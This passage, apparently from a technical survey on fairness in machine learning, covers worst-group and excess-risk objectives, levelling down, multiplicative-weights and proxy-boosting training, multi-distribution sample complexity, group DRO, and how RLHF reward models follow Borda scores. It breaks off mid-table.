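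In the invented comment example, groups 1 and 2 see the same mix of comments, but 90% of group 1's judgements and 30% of group 2's favour removing a joke. Suppose the filter removes every joke and the developer checks it against labels pooled equally from both groups. Both groups then have an error rate of 12%, and their false-positive and false-negative rates are also equal. This check could not have found a difference, because any shared set of labels gives both groups identical rates when their inputs are the same and the filter doesn't know the user's group. When each group's own labels are used instead, the error rate is 6% for group 1 and 18% for group 2, and the false-positive rates are 2.6% and 15.6% respectively.

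Measuring errors against each group's own labels reveals the problem, but it can make equalized odds useless as a goal. Jokes make up a larger share of the comments group 2 wants to keep than of those group 1 wants to keep, so a filter that removes jokes more often than arguments always has a higher false-positive rate for group 2. The rates are equal only if the filter removes jokes and arguments equally often, which means ignoring the comments' content. The same is true of the false-negative rates. Requiring equal overall error rates is less destructive here, since removing half of the jokes at random gives each group an error of 0.14.

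Demographic parity needs no labels, so disagreement about them can't affect it. But in this example every filter satisfies demographic parity, including one that removes all jokes and one that removes none.

### Levelling down

Suppose the lowest achievable error rates are 0.05 for group 1 and 0.20 for group 2, and one model achieves both. Equal error rates then require group 1's rate to rise to at least 0.20. A developer could do this by deliberately making some of group 1's decisions wrong. At 0.20, group 1 would suffer 15 more errors per 100 decisions, with no reduction in group 2's errors.

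Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the general objection that reducing inequality is no improvement if it only makes the better-off worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues think the objection is especially strong in medicine, where missing more cancers in one group does not help patients in another. They also argue that levelling down shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, and conclude that developers can rarely justify it in practice.

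Enforcing equal error can produce levelling down. If $\lambda$ rises above $s_1$ in the formula, the weight on group 1's error becomes negative, so making more mistakes on group 1 improves the training objective. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* that algorithms for equal error generally need such negative weights, which also make squared error much harder to minimize.

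One experiment used arrest records from Broward County, Florida, to compare two algorithms for predicting whether people would reoffend. One equalizes error across groups, and the other minimizes the highest group error. The groups were defined by race and by sex. Minimizing the highest error gave a worst group error of about 0.325, with other groups as low as 0.295. Equalizing the errors gave every group an error of 0.38 to 0.39, so even the groups it was supposed to help did worse. These errors were measured on the training data, so they show how each requirement affects the fit, not how well either model would predict new cases.

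Levelling down also happens in deployed systems. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to reduce differences in who sees ads for opportunities such as jobs. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads, and the settlement's metrics do not prevent this.

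Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum standards for every group, such as a lowest acceptable rate of detecting cancer. A cap $\gamma$ on each group's error works similarly. Enforcing the cap adds $\lambda_k(R_k - \gamma)$ to the objective, with $\lambda_k \ge 0$, so it can only raise the weight on a group's error and never rewards mistakes. The cap has to be achievable. If the lowest achievable errors for two groups are 0.05 and 0.20, no model meets a cap of 0.15 for both. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) considers a rule that keeps equality as a goal but adds a threshold for each group, based on how the group would fare without any fairness requirement. This rule also prevents levelling down.

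### Unequal errors from the best possible model

Developers often check fairness by measuring a model's performance separately for each group, a practice called disaggregated evaluation. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that a performance gap between groups is unreliable evidence of a fault. A model can be the best possible for every group and still perform differently across them, even with unlimited representative data.

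In the comment example, groups 2 and 3 hold the same opinions, and keeping every comment is the best policy for both. The policy's error is still higher for group 3 (0.175) than for group 2 (0.10), because members within each group disagree about jokes, and jokes make up half of group 3's comments but only a fifth of group 2's.

Pfohl and colleagues separate such gaps from other problems by comparing a group's performance with that of the whole population, reweighted to have the group's mix of inputs. The same method can compare two groups. Reweighting group 2's comments so that half are jokes changes its error to 0.175 and removes the gap, because the groups differ only in their inputs. Reweighting does not change the gap between groups 1 and 2, because they already have the same inputs and disagree about outputs.

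Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on American census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in inputs explained more of the gaps between groups when the model predicted whether people earned over $50,000 than when it predicted whether they had public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding a person's group to the model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that people from different groups had different chances of having public insurance even when their recorded characteristics were the same.

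A model can be bad even if the gap between groups disappears after reweighting. When groups differ only in their inputs, even a very bad group-blind model passes the test, because it performs equally badly for every group on the same inputs. The analysis is also only appropriate if accurately predicting the recorded labels is the right goal for every group, so the earlier problem of whose labels count remains.

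### Protecting the worst-off group

The worst-group principle selects the model whose highest group risk is lowest. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) traces it to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who didn't know their place in society would choose the arrangement whose worst position is best. By the same reasoning, people who didn't know their group would choose the model whose worst-off group has the lowest risk.

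Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions and people's prospects over a lifetime. The group with the highest error from a comment filter may be well off otherwise, so Rawls's argument doesn't automatically apply to the filter. Harsanyi also imagined people choosing without knowing their position, and concluded that they would maximize average utility. Someone who prefers the worst-group principle must either be extremely cautious or believe that the worst-off have a special claim.

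Martinez and colleagues introduced protection of the worst-off group as a fairness criterion for classifiers. They also required the model to be Pareto optimal, so that no group suffers unnecessary harm. Diana and colleagues developed algorithms with guarantees, the most basic of which repeatedly trains a model to minimize a weighted average of the group errors, then raises the weights of groups with high errors. The final model is a random choice among all the models trained. With $K$ groups, $\ln K / (2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds bring the worst group's error to within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable, if the training in each round is exact. For four groups and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is about 280 rounds.

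Minimizing the highest group error never leaves any group worse off than the best equal-error model does. If the equal-error model gives every group an error of $c$, the lowest achievable maximum is at most $c$, so no group's error exceeds $c$. Diana and colleagues tested both objectives on data on bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups. Switching from the worst-group objective to equal error raised the error in winter and autumn and left it unchanged in spring and summer.

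Minimizing the highest group error doesn't distinguish between models that tie on it. If one group's error can't go below 0.20, a model with errors of (0.20, 0.19, 0.05) ties with one with errors of (0.20, 0.06, 0.05). Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, extend the principle by minimizing the highest error, then the second-highest among the models that remain, then the third-highest and so on. The second model is better under this rule.

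Exact lexicographic fairness is very sensitive to small measurement errors. In a version of the paper's example, one classifier has group errors of (0.500, 0.500, 0) and another has (0.502, 0, 0.500). The exact rule picks the first because its highest error is lower by 0.002. But suppose the learner slightly overestimates the lowest achievable maximum and allows 0.501. It can then pick between the two classifiers by coin flip, which gives expected errors of (0.501, 0.25, 0.25). This lowers the second-highest error from 0.5 to 0.25 but raises the third-highest from 0 to 0.25. The paper therefore uses an approximate definition that tolerates such mistakes. Its algorithm limits the sums of the highest errors, such as the sum for any two groups, because limits on the second-highest error alone are harder to optimize.

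### Raw risk or excess risk

The worst-group principle can be applied to raw risks or to excess risks. Suppose again that the lowest achievable errors are 0.05 and 0.20, but the developer has to choose between two models, neither of which achieves both.

| Model | Group 1's error | Group 2's error | Highest error | Highest excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
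| Even | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The preferred model is the even one under raw risk and the uneven one under excess risk. The even model quadruples group 1's error and lowers group 2's by 0.01. If group 1 has 9,900 users, group 2 has 100 and each user faces one decision, choosing the even model causes 1,485 more errors in group 1 and prevents one in group 2. The lexicographic rule also selects the even model, because it takes group 1 into account only when the highest errors are tied.

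Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed minimizing the highest excess risk for this reason, but they also give an example in which it does badly. Three models have risks of (0, 1), (0.50, 0.90) and, with a small number filled in, (0.51, 0.40). The lowest risks for the two groups are 0 and 0.40, so the models' highest excess risks are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.51. Minimizing the highest excess risk therefore selects the second model, whose risk is 0.01 lower than the third model's for the first group but 0.50 higher for the second. Minimizing the highest raw risk would select the third model, which seems much better.

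Both mistakes have the same cause. A maximum ignores every loss except the largest, so a tiny gain for one group can outweigh a huge harm to another. Diana and colleagues' relaxed algorithm reduces the problem by minimizing average error subject to a cap on every group's error. In the table, a cap of 0.21 allows the uneven model, which has the lower average error.

The relaxed algorithm also lets a developer see how much overall error rises as the worst-off group gets more protection. On the Florida data, the model with the lowest overall error had a false-positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. Capping that rate at 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39. Eliminating false positives, which any model can do by never predicting that someone will reoffend, gave an overall error of 0.44.

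For an output conflict, excess risk seems the better measure because it shows how much risk sharing a model adds for each group. In the comment example, minimizing the highest raw risk removes half of the jokes, while minimizing the highest excess risk removes two thirds. Using raw risk is more favourable to group 2 because its members disagree more with each other about jokes, which raises the group's lowest achievable risk. That disagreement exists whichever filter is used, so it is a poor reason for group 1 to concede more.

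The choice is less clear when the groups differ only in their priorities. Suppose black ice that the car's sensors can't detect keeps the risk in the snowy city at 1% or more, while the risk in the desert city could be 0.1%. Minimizing the highest raw risk would permit any desert risk up to 1%, even if one model could achieve the lowest possible risk in both cities. Minimizing the highest excess risk would select that model. But an unavoidable crash injures people as badly as an avoidable one, and a developer who looked only at excess risk would overlook the danger in the snowy city. Excess risk is therefore better for training with the current sensors, while raw risk is better for deciding where new sensors are needed.

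Han and colleagues raise another objection to excess risk. When they used age to predict the incomes of workers in North Dakota, the largest possible improvement over a constant prediction was about ten times larger for non-white workers than for white workers. Minimizing the highest excess risk captured 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, who would have been better off with the constant. The two groups' excess risks were still nearly equal, at about 1.8 for non-white workers and 1.74 for white workers if the possible improvements are scaled to 10 and 1.

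Han and colleagues instead maximize the smallest relative improvement over a baseline model $f_0$:

$$\rho_k(f) = \frac{R_k(f_0) - R_k(f)}{R_k(f_0) - R_k^*},$$

where $R_k^*$ is here the group's lowest risk within the model class. Both groups in North Dakota then get 57%. If the class contains the baseline, no group ends up worse off than under it. The measure also stays the same if one group's losses are multiplied by ten, which avoids part of the difficulty of comparing losses. Possible improvements differed by more than a factor of two in 26% of the 400 combinations of state, grouping and feature that the researchers examined.

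Relative improvement has a weakness in that it depends on the baseline. An average income is a fairly neutral baseline, but there may be no neutral baseline when groups disagree about outputs. If the baseline is a website that keeps every comment, group 2 already has what it wants. Its possible improvement is zero, so $\rho_2$ is undefined, and a rule against harming any group would prevent the website from removing any jokes.

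### How the groups are drawn

The worst-group principle has one advantage over equal weights. Dividing group 2 into four communities with identical opinions and inputs leaves the highest risk unchanged, although it changed the outcome of an equally weighted sum.

Dividing a group matters when its members fare differently. A group with an error of 0.10 may consist of 90% who have an error of 0.05 and 10% who have an error of 0.55. A developer who measures only the whole group will not see the 0.55. Diana and colleagues' methods allow overlapping groups, so they can protect women, Black people and Black women at the same time. Adding a group can raise the lowest achievable maximum group error but cannot reduce it, so protecting more groups may mean higher error for everyone else.

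Finer divisions also produce smaller groups, whose measured errors are less reliable. Suppose there are 100 groups of 50 people, and each group has a true error of 0.10. There is about a 92% chance that at least one group will have a measured error of 0.20 or more, and a worst-group objective would concentrate on that group even though its true error is no higher than the others'. Diana and colleagues' bound on the difference between training error and true error likewise depends mainly on the size of the smallest group.

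To use excess risk, the developer also has to estimate each group's lowest possible risk. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows how to estimate these values during training and keep the resulting bias under control. Estimates for small groups can still be poor. Konti and colleagues lower each estimate by a safety margin so that they don't overlook a group that could improve. In a test on four cardiology hospitals, the margin reduced the estimate for a Swiss hospital with 123 patients from 0.237 to 0.027, which made the hospital seem to have far more avoidable loss than it probably did. When the hospitals shared no features, the method's highest excess loss was 0.219, compared with 0.178 to 0.201 for the alternatives. The researchers suspect that the unreliable estimates were partly responsible.

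Adding a moderate fairness penalty to the average loss can protect the worst-off group better on new data than minimizing the highest excess loss among groups. In *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026), the task was to compress 288 activity measurements per person into two numbers while losing as little information as possible. Minimizing the highest excess loss worked best on the training data, but on new data the moderate penalty typically reduced the highest excess loss more and raised the average loss less.

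*Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) suggests minimizing the average of the $k$ highest group risks, so that a single unusual group can't determine the outcome. With $k = 1$ this is the worst-group objective, and with $k$ equal to the number of groups it is an equally weighted average. Any value in between protects a group that is far worse off than the rest less than the worst-group objective does.

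## Training by reweighting groups, and how much data it takes

To protect the worst-off group or cap each group's error, developers usually train on a weighted mix of the groups' data and keep raising the weights of the groups the model performs badly on. Developers who can also choose which groups to collect new data from can collect more from those groups, and may then need far fewer examples.

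### Multiplicative weights

Worst-group training amounts to a game between two players. One picks a model $f$ to minimize the weighted average of the group risks, $\sum_k q_k R_k(f)$, and the other picks the group weights $q_k$, which add up to 1, to maximize it. For any fixed model, the second player does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest risk, so the first player's safest choice is the model whose highest group risk is lowest.

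If all the weight moved to the worst-off group in every round, the model would lurch from one group to another. The multiplicative weights method moves it gradually. After each round it multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's risk, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

$$q_k \;\leftarrow\; \frac{q_k\, e^{\eta R_k}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{\eta R_j}}.$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change.

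In the earlier example, two groups agree on every output, but the model has only enough capacity to get two of the three kinds of input right. Suppose the weights start at the population shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and $\eta = 1$.

| Round | Weight, group 1 | Weight, group 2 | Kind the best model gets wrong | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | C | 0.1 | 0.6 |
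| 2 | 0.708 | 0.292 | C | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.595 | 0.405 | B | 0.3 | 0.3 |

After round 1, group 1's weight becomes $0.8 \times e^{0.1} = 0.884$ and group 2's becomes $0.2 \times e^{0.6} = 0.364$. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.708 and 0.292. The errors are the same in round 2, and the same update lowers group 1's weight below 0.6, where the best model changes. From round 3 on, the errors are equal, so the weights stop changing.

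The method returns a random mixture, which picks one of the models from all the rounds with equal probability. After 10 rounds, group 2's expected error is 0.36 because the mixture still includes the first two models. After 100 rounds, it is 0.306.

The step size affects which models training reaches. With $\eta = 4$, group 1's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.35 after one round, and the best model for the new weights gets A wrong instead of C. The next update restores the original weights, so training alternates between these two models forever. Their mixture gives each group an error of 0.35, and training never reaches the model that gives both groups an error of 0.3.

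With a small step, the method works because a group whose risk stays high gains weight exponentially. The growth of the total weight before rescaling is limited by the weighted average risk, which the first player keeps low. No group's weight can exceed the total, so no group's risk can stay far above the average for many rounds.

### Proxy-boosting

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use multiplicative weights in proxy-boosting, an algorithm they published in October 2026. It is part of their Aligned-PAC learning framework, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs. The developer writes many requirements, called proxies, instead of a single training objective. Each proxy $i$ has its own loss, input distribution and threshold $\tau_i$, the highest average loss that the developer will accept.

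For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far the model departs from human driving on ordinary roads, while another limits collisions in hazardous situations. The model gets no credit for doing better than a threshold requires, so closer imitation on ordinary roads cannot make up for collisions. The framework also applies to groups, with each group's loss based on the outputs it considers correct and a threshold that caps its risk.

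The algorithm starts with equal weights on $n$ requirements and repeats three steps for $B$ rounds:

1. Train a model to minimize the weighted average of the losses.
2. Draw fresh examples for each requirement and compute the violation $\hat v_i$, which is the model's average loss on them minus $\tau_i$. It is negative if the model does better than the threshold.
3. Multiply each requirement's weight by $e^{\eta \hat v_i}$ and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

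The output is again a random mixture of the $B$ models, and it can meet thresholds that none of those models meets. In the earlier example of strict and lenient comment filters, the developer might cap each group's excess risk at 0.15. If training returns the strict filter first, group 2's weight rises and the next round returns the lenient one. Each filter exceeds one group's cap, but an equal mixture gives both groups an expected excess risk of 0.11. The guarantee applies only to this expected risk, not to each model in the mixture.

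The theorem assumes that a single model in the class beats every threshold by at least some slack $\gamma > 0$. In the example, the medium filter, with an excess risk of 0.12 for both groups, satisfies this with a slack of 0.03. The theorem also assumes that step 1 always comes within some $\xi < \gamma$ of the lowest possible weighted loss. Let $\rho = \gamma - \xi$. With $\eta = \rho/2$ and one fresh example per requirement in each round,

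$$B \;\ge\; \frac{32 \ln\big((n+1)/\delta\big)}{\rho^2}$$

rounds are enough for the mixture to beat every threshold by at least $\rho/4$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

For ten requirements, $\rho = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 17,300 rounds, each with its own model. For 1,000 requirements it is only 31,700, because the number grows with the logarithm of $n$. Halving $\rho$ would quadruple the number of rounds. The number is high largely because each round measures each violation on a single example. The paper's more general bound implies that about 1,850 rounds are enough for the ten requirements if each round draws ten fresh examples per requirement. That is still a lot of training for a large network, even if each round starts from the previous model.

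The theorem assumes that training in step 1 comes close to the best possible result on new data under every weighting that arises. This is a strong assumption, and ordinary neural-network training doesn't guarantee it. The theorem's count of examples also excludes those used in step 1.

It covers only the requirements used in training, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a separate test for other requirements. Suppose a developer serves many communities. The developer draws 120 of them at random, independently of training, and checks the model against each community's threshold using 139 fresh examples per community, or 16,680 in total. If the model misses the threshold by more than 0.05 in over 5% of all communities, it has at most a 5% chance of passing all 120 checks. However, a good model can also fail the test, because a model that only just meets a threshold will often miss it on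 a small sample.

### Thresholds that no model can meet

An output conflict can make the theorem's main assumption false. In the version of the three-kind example where the groups disagree about every input, the worst-off group's error is at least 0.25, so no model, random or not, can meet a threshold of 0.20 for both groups. Proxy-boosting with a small step would settle near an error of 0.25 for each group, and more rounds or more data would not help.

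If even the best model for some set of weights has a positive weighted violation, no model in the class meets all the thresholds, because a model that did would have a weighted violation of zero or less. In this example, the two errors always sum to at least 0.5, so with equal weights every model has an average violation of at least 0.05, and none meets both thresholds.

This doesn't show the developer why the thresholds are out of reach. When the groups agreed but the model had capacity for only two kinds of input, the lowest achievable maximum was 0.3, so thresholds of 0.20 would be out of reach there too. A larger model would solve the problem in that case, but not when the groups conflict.

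If the conflict is real, the developer has to raise the thresholds, and the new thresholds determine how the loss is split between the groups. The developer could set both thresholds to 0.30, or set them to 0.15 for group 1 and 0.45 for group 2. Both pairs are achievable with 0.05 to spare, and the algorithm treats them as equally acceptable.

### How many examples the groups need together

In *Collaborative PAC Learning*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017) began the study of how much data is needed to serve several groups. In one of their examples, hospitals with different patients want to share one classifier for a disease. Blum and colleagues assume that a single rule labels every hospital's patients correctly, so the hospitals differ only in priorities. The simplest approach is to collect enough data from each hospital to learn the task there, then pool it all. With $K$ hospitals,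 this takes $K$ times as many examples as one hospital needs.

Blum and colleagues reduce the factor from $K$ to about $(\ln K)^2$, or from 100 to about 21 for 100 hospitals, ignoring constants. Their algorithm uses the fact that a model with a low average error across hospitals must have a low error at most of them. It trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the hospitals where earlier models did badly, until at each hospital at least 60% of the models are accurate. The final classifier takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong on a patient only if at least a sixth of the models that are accurate at that patient's hospital are wrong too, so its error there is at most six times their average error.

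Later work removed the assumption of a perfect classifier. The goal of multi-distribution learning is to bring the highest group risk within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable maximum. Let $K$ be the number of groups and $d$ the model class's VC dimension, the measure of its richness introduced earlier. As Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) show in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, the number of examples needed is on the order of

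$$\frac{d + K}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{with adaptive sampling, and} \quad \frac{d\,K}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{without it},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With adaptive sampling, the learner decides which group to sample next on the basis of the data so far. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reached nearly the same rate at about the same time.

With 50 groups, $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, learning takes 60,000 examples with adaptive sampling and 2,000,000 without it, ignoring constants. The 60,000 consists of 40,000 to learn the shared model and 400 per group, about enough to measure one group's error to within 0.05. Without adaptive sampling, the sample sizes have to be set before it is clear which groups are hard, so each group needs enough examples to learn the whole task there.

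This saving depends on two conditions. First, the learner must be allowed to return a random mixture of models. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding a single non-random model from the class can again take on the order of $dK/\varepsilon^2$ examples, even with adaptive sampling. A developer who wants identical comments to get identical treatment may therefore need 2,000,000 examples instead of 60,000. Second, the developer must choose the worst-group objective in advance. Wegel and colleagues showed that learning the best compromise for every possible set of weights takes $dK/\varepsilon^2$ examples, whether or not sampling is adaptive.

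Adaptive sampling also takes time, because each round of collection has to wait for the results of the last. Earlier methods could need thousands of rounds, and some drew only one example per round. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) reduces the number of rounds to about $\sqrt{K}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. When a perfect classifier exists, three rounds are enough to reduce the factor of $K$ in the amount of data needed to about $\sqrt{K}$.

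An example based on one of their proofs shows what each round contributes. Suppose that 89 of 100 groups need 100 examples each, ten need 1,000 each and one needs 10,000, but nobody knows how many any given group needs.

- With one round, the learner has to draw 10,000 examples from every group, or 1,000,000 in total.
- With two rounds, it can draw 1,000 from every group and then 10,000 from the one it still gets wrong, for 110,000.
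- With three rounds, it can draw 100 from every group, 1,000 from the remaining 11 and 10,000 from the last, for 31,000.

A car company that has to wait for winter to collect data on snow may be able to run three rounds, but not a thousand.

### Noisy labels and the cost of checking

In the driving case, the groups agree on the best output, but some labels are wrong. For a single group, if each label is wrong with a probability safely below one half, about $d/\varepsilon$ examples are enough instead of $d/\varepsilon^2$. One might therefore hope that $K$ groups with the same best classifier would need only about $(d+K)/\varepsilon$, much less than groups that disagree.

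Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that this is impossible. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, the number of examples needed is at least on the order of

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + K \min\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\, \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The second term counts the examples needed for checking, because a model that works for most groups may fail for one, and the learner has to find out which. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, even the best classifier disagrees with 25% of them, so when $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the learner has to distinguish a disagreement rate of 25% from one of 26%. That takes about $1/\varepsilon^2 = 10{,}000$ examples per group. The learner can instead use $d/\varepsilon$ examples from the group to learn its best classifier, then compare the model with that classifier.

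With 50 groups, $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 600,000 examples, of which 500,000 are for checking. The hoped-for rate would give 105,000. Training every group separately would take 5,000,000, so sharing data still saves a lot. With $d = 20$, however, learning a group from scratch takes 2,000 examples, fewer than the 10,000 per group needed to check the shared model, so sharing data saves nothing beyond constant and logarithmic factors. The bound holds even if the learner may give each group a different model.

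Protecting groups by excess risk can require even more data. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that if the learner must come within $\varepsilon$ of each group's own lowest error, and that error is unknown, the bound gains a term of $K\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon$. In the example with $d = 1{,}000$, this adds about 158,000 examples.

Besides data, methods based on the two-player game need a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, as Manoj and Patel (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*. For linear regression with squared loss, they reduce this to about $K^{1/3}/\varepsilon^{2/3}$, though each step requires solving a system of linear equations. For 64 groups and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two expressions are 10,000 and 86.

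They also study objectives between the average and the worst-group loss, formed by raising each group's loss to a power before averaging. A power of 1 gives the ordinary average, and very high powers approach the worst-group objective. Squaring gives large losses more influence without ignoring the others. For the two models compared earlier, with errors of (0.05, 0.21) and (0.20, 0.20), the sums of squares are 0.047 and 0.080, so squaring selects the first, unlike the worst-group objective.

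### Group DRO and large networks

The best-known use of the game for neural networks is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) made it practical. Its algorithm makes a small update to the group weights and another to the model after each small batch of examples, instead of training a complete model for each set of weights. It takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training and returns a single network. The proof that it converges applies only to convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

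They tested it on three datasets in which a misleading pattern holds for most examples. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to predict the hair colour of celebrities, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" usually signal a contradiction. Each combination of label and misleading feature is a group. These groups don't disagree about outputs, so the results concern rare inputs rather than conflicting preferences.

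At first, group DRO did little. When the networks trained until they fitted the data, its worst-group accuracy was 41.1% on CelebA, the same as with ordinary training, and 66.4% on MultiNLI, up from 65.7%. Only Waterbirds improved much, from 60.0% to 76.9%. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss left in any group, so raising a group's weight changes almost nothing. The rare groups did badly because the networks had memorized their few examples instead of learning patterns that carried over to new ones.

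Reweighting groups made a difference again when regularization kept the network from fitting its training data perfectly. With a strong penalty on large parameters, group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on Waterbirds' worst group and 86.7% on CelebA's. Ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, because it sacrificed accuracy on the rare groups to fit the common ones. On MultiNLI the penalty didn't help, but stopping training early did.

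Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with a simpler method that gives every group equal weight throughout training. The table shows each method's accuracy on its worst group after tuning.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal weights achieved most of the improvement on the two image tasks but none on MultiNLI, where they overemphasized a rare group. Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points below that of ordinary training.

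Memorization can cause the same problem when groups disagree about outputs. If each comment appears only once in the data, a large enough network can memorize every label, whichever group supplied it. But when a comment appears with conflicting labels from both groups, no group-blind model can fit both, so some loss remains and the weights keep their effect.

*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that reweighting affects larger models less than smaller ones. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten each. With ordinary training, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only at step 183. With higher weights on the rare digits, it learned all four by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model,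 both kinds of training end at the same point, so reweighting changes only the order of learning, and stopping early preserves the benefit.

A large language model may be unable to fit all its training data. In that case, the group weights can still affect the model at the end of training, as the share of biographies did in Gu and colleagues' experiment. Developers have extended group DRO to large language models. For example, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats prompts of different difficulty as groups and puts more weight on the difficult ones.

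Two other recent methods limit how far the weights can move. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) penalizes unequal weights. The best weights are then proportional to $e^{L_k/\lambda}$, where $L_k$ is group $k$'s loss and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. For losses of 0.6 and 0.1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 if $\lambda = 0.5$, but 0.52 and 0.48 if $\lambda = 5$. *STaR-DRO* (2026) tracks each group's difficulty over time and raises the weights only of groups that remain difficult, up to a limit. According to the paper, reweighting every group can amplify noise when each has few examples, as is common in preference data.

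Reweighting can also cause levelling down. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu and Hernandez (2026) simulated 3,000 datasets in which a model had to predict an event that happened to 7–14% of people. Reweighting brought the groups' false-negative rates closer together, partly by raising the rate in the group where the event was more common. When that group was a minority, its rate rose by six percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. This increase accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the extra missed cases.

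## Learning one language-model policy from conflicting preferences

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons between responses. If those people want different things, training has to combine their judgements into one policy, which gives each possible response a probability. Developers seldom choose how to combine the judgements, but under ideal conditions the standard method ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century.

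### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read a prompt and two responses and pick the response they prefer. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends on the difference between the scores:

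$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards without moving too far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this step. The objective is the average reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy is from the reference. For a single prompt, the best possible policy satisfies

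$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

When $\tau$ is small, slight differences in reward change the policy a lot. If $\tau = 0.1$ and one response's reward is 0.3 higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by about 20. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leads to the same policy under ideal conditions, but it trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

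*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods treat annotators as interchangeable. If annotators choose one response over another 60% of the time, the fitted scores are the same whether every annotator is a little unsure or two groups firmly disagree.

### Why the rewards follow Borda scores

Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from a distribution $\mu$, collects unlimited comparisons and can give every response its own score. Let $P(y \succ z)$ now be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, counting a comparison of a response with itself as a tie. The Borda score of $y$ is its chance of beating a randomly drawn candidate:

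$$B(y) = \sum_z \mu(z)\, P(y \succ z).$$

At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For every response $y$, this gives

$$\sum_z \mu(z)\, \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = B(y).$$

The fitted model therefore predicts each response's average win rate correctly, although it may be wrong about particular pairs. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The proof doesn't require the annotators to agree.

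Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A > B > C and 40% rank them B > C > A. The developer compares every pair equally often.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first response | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
| A with C | 60% | 78% |
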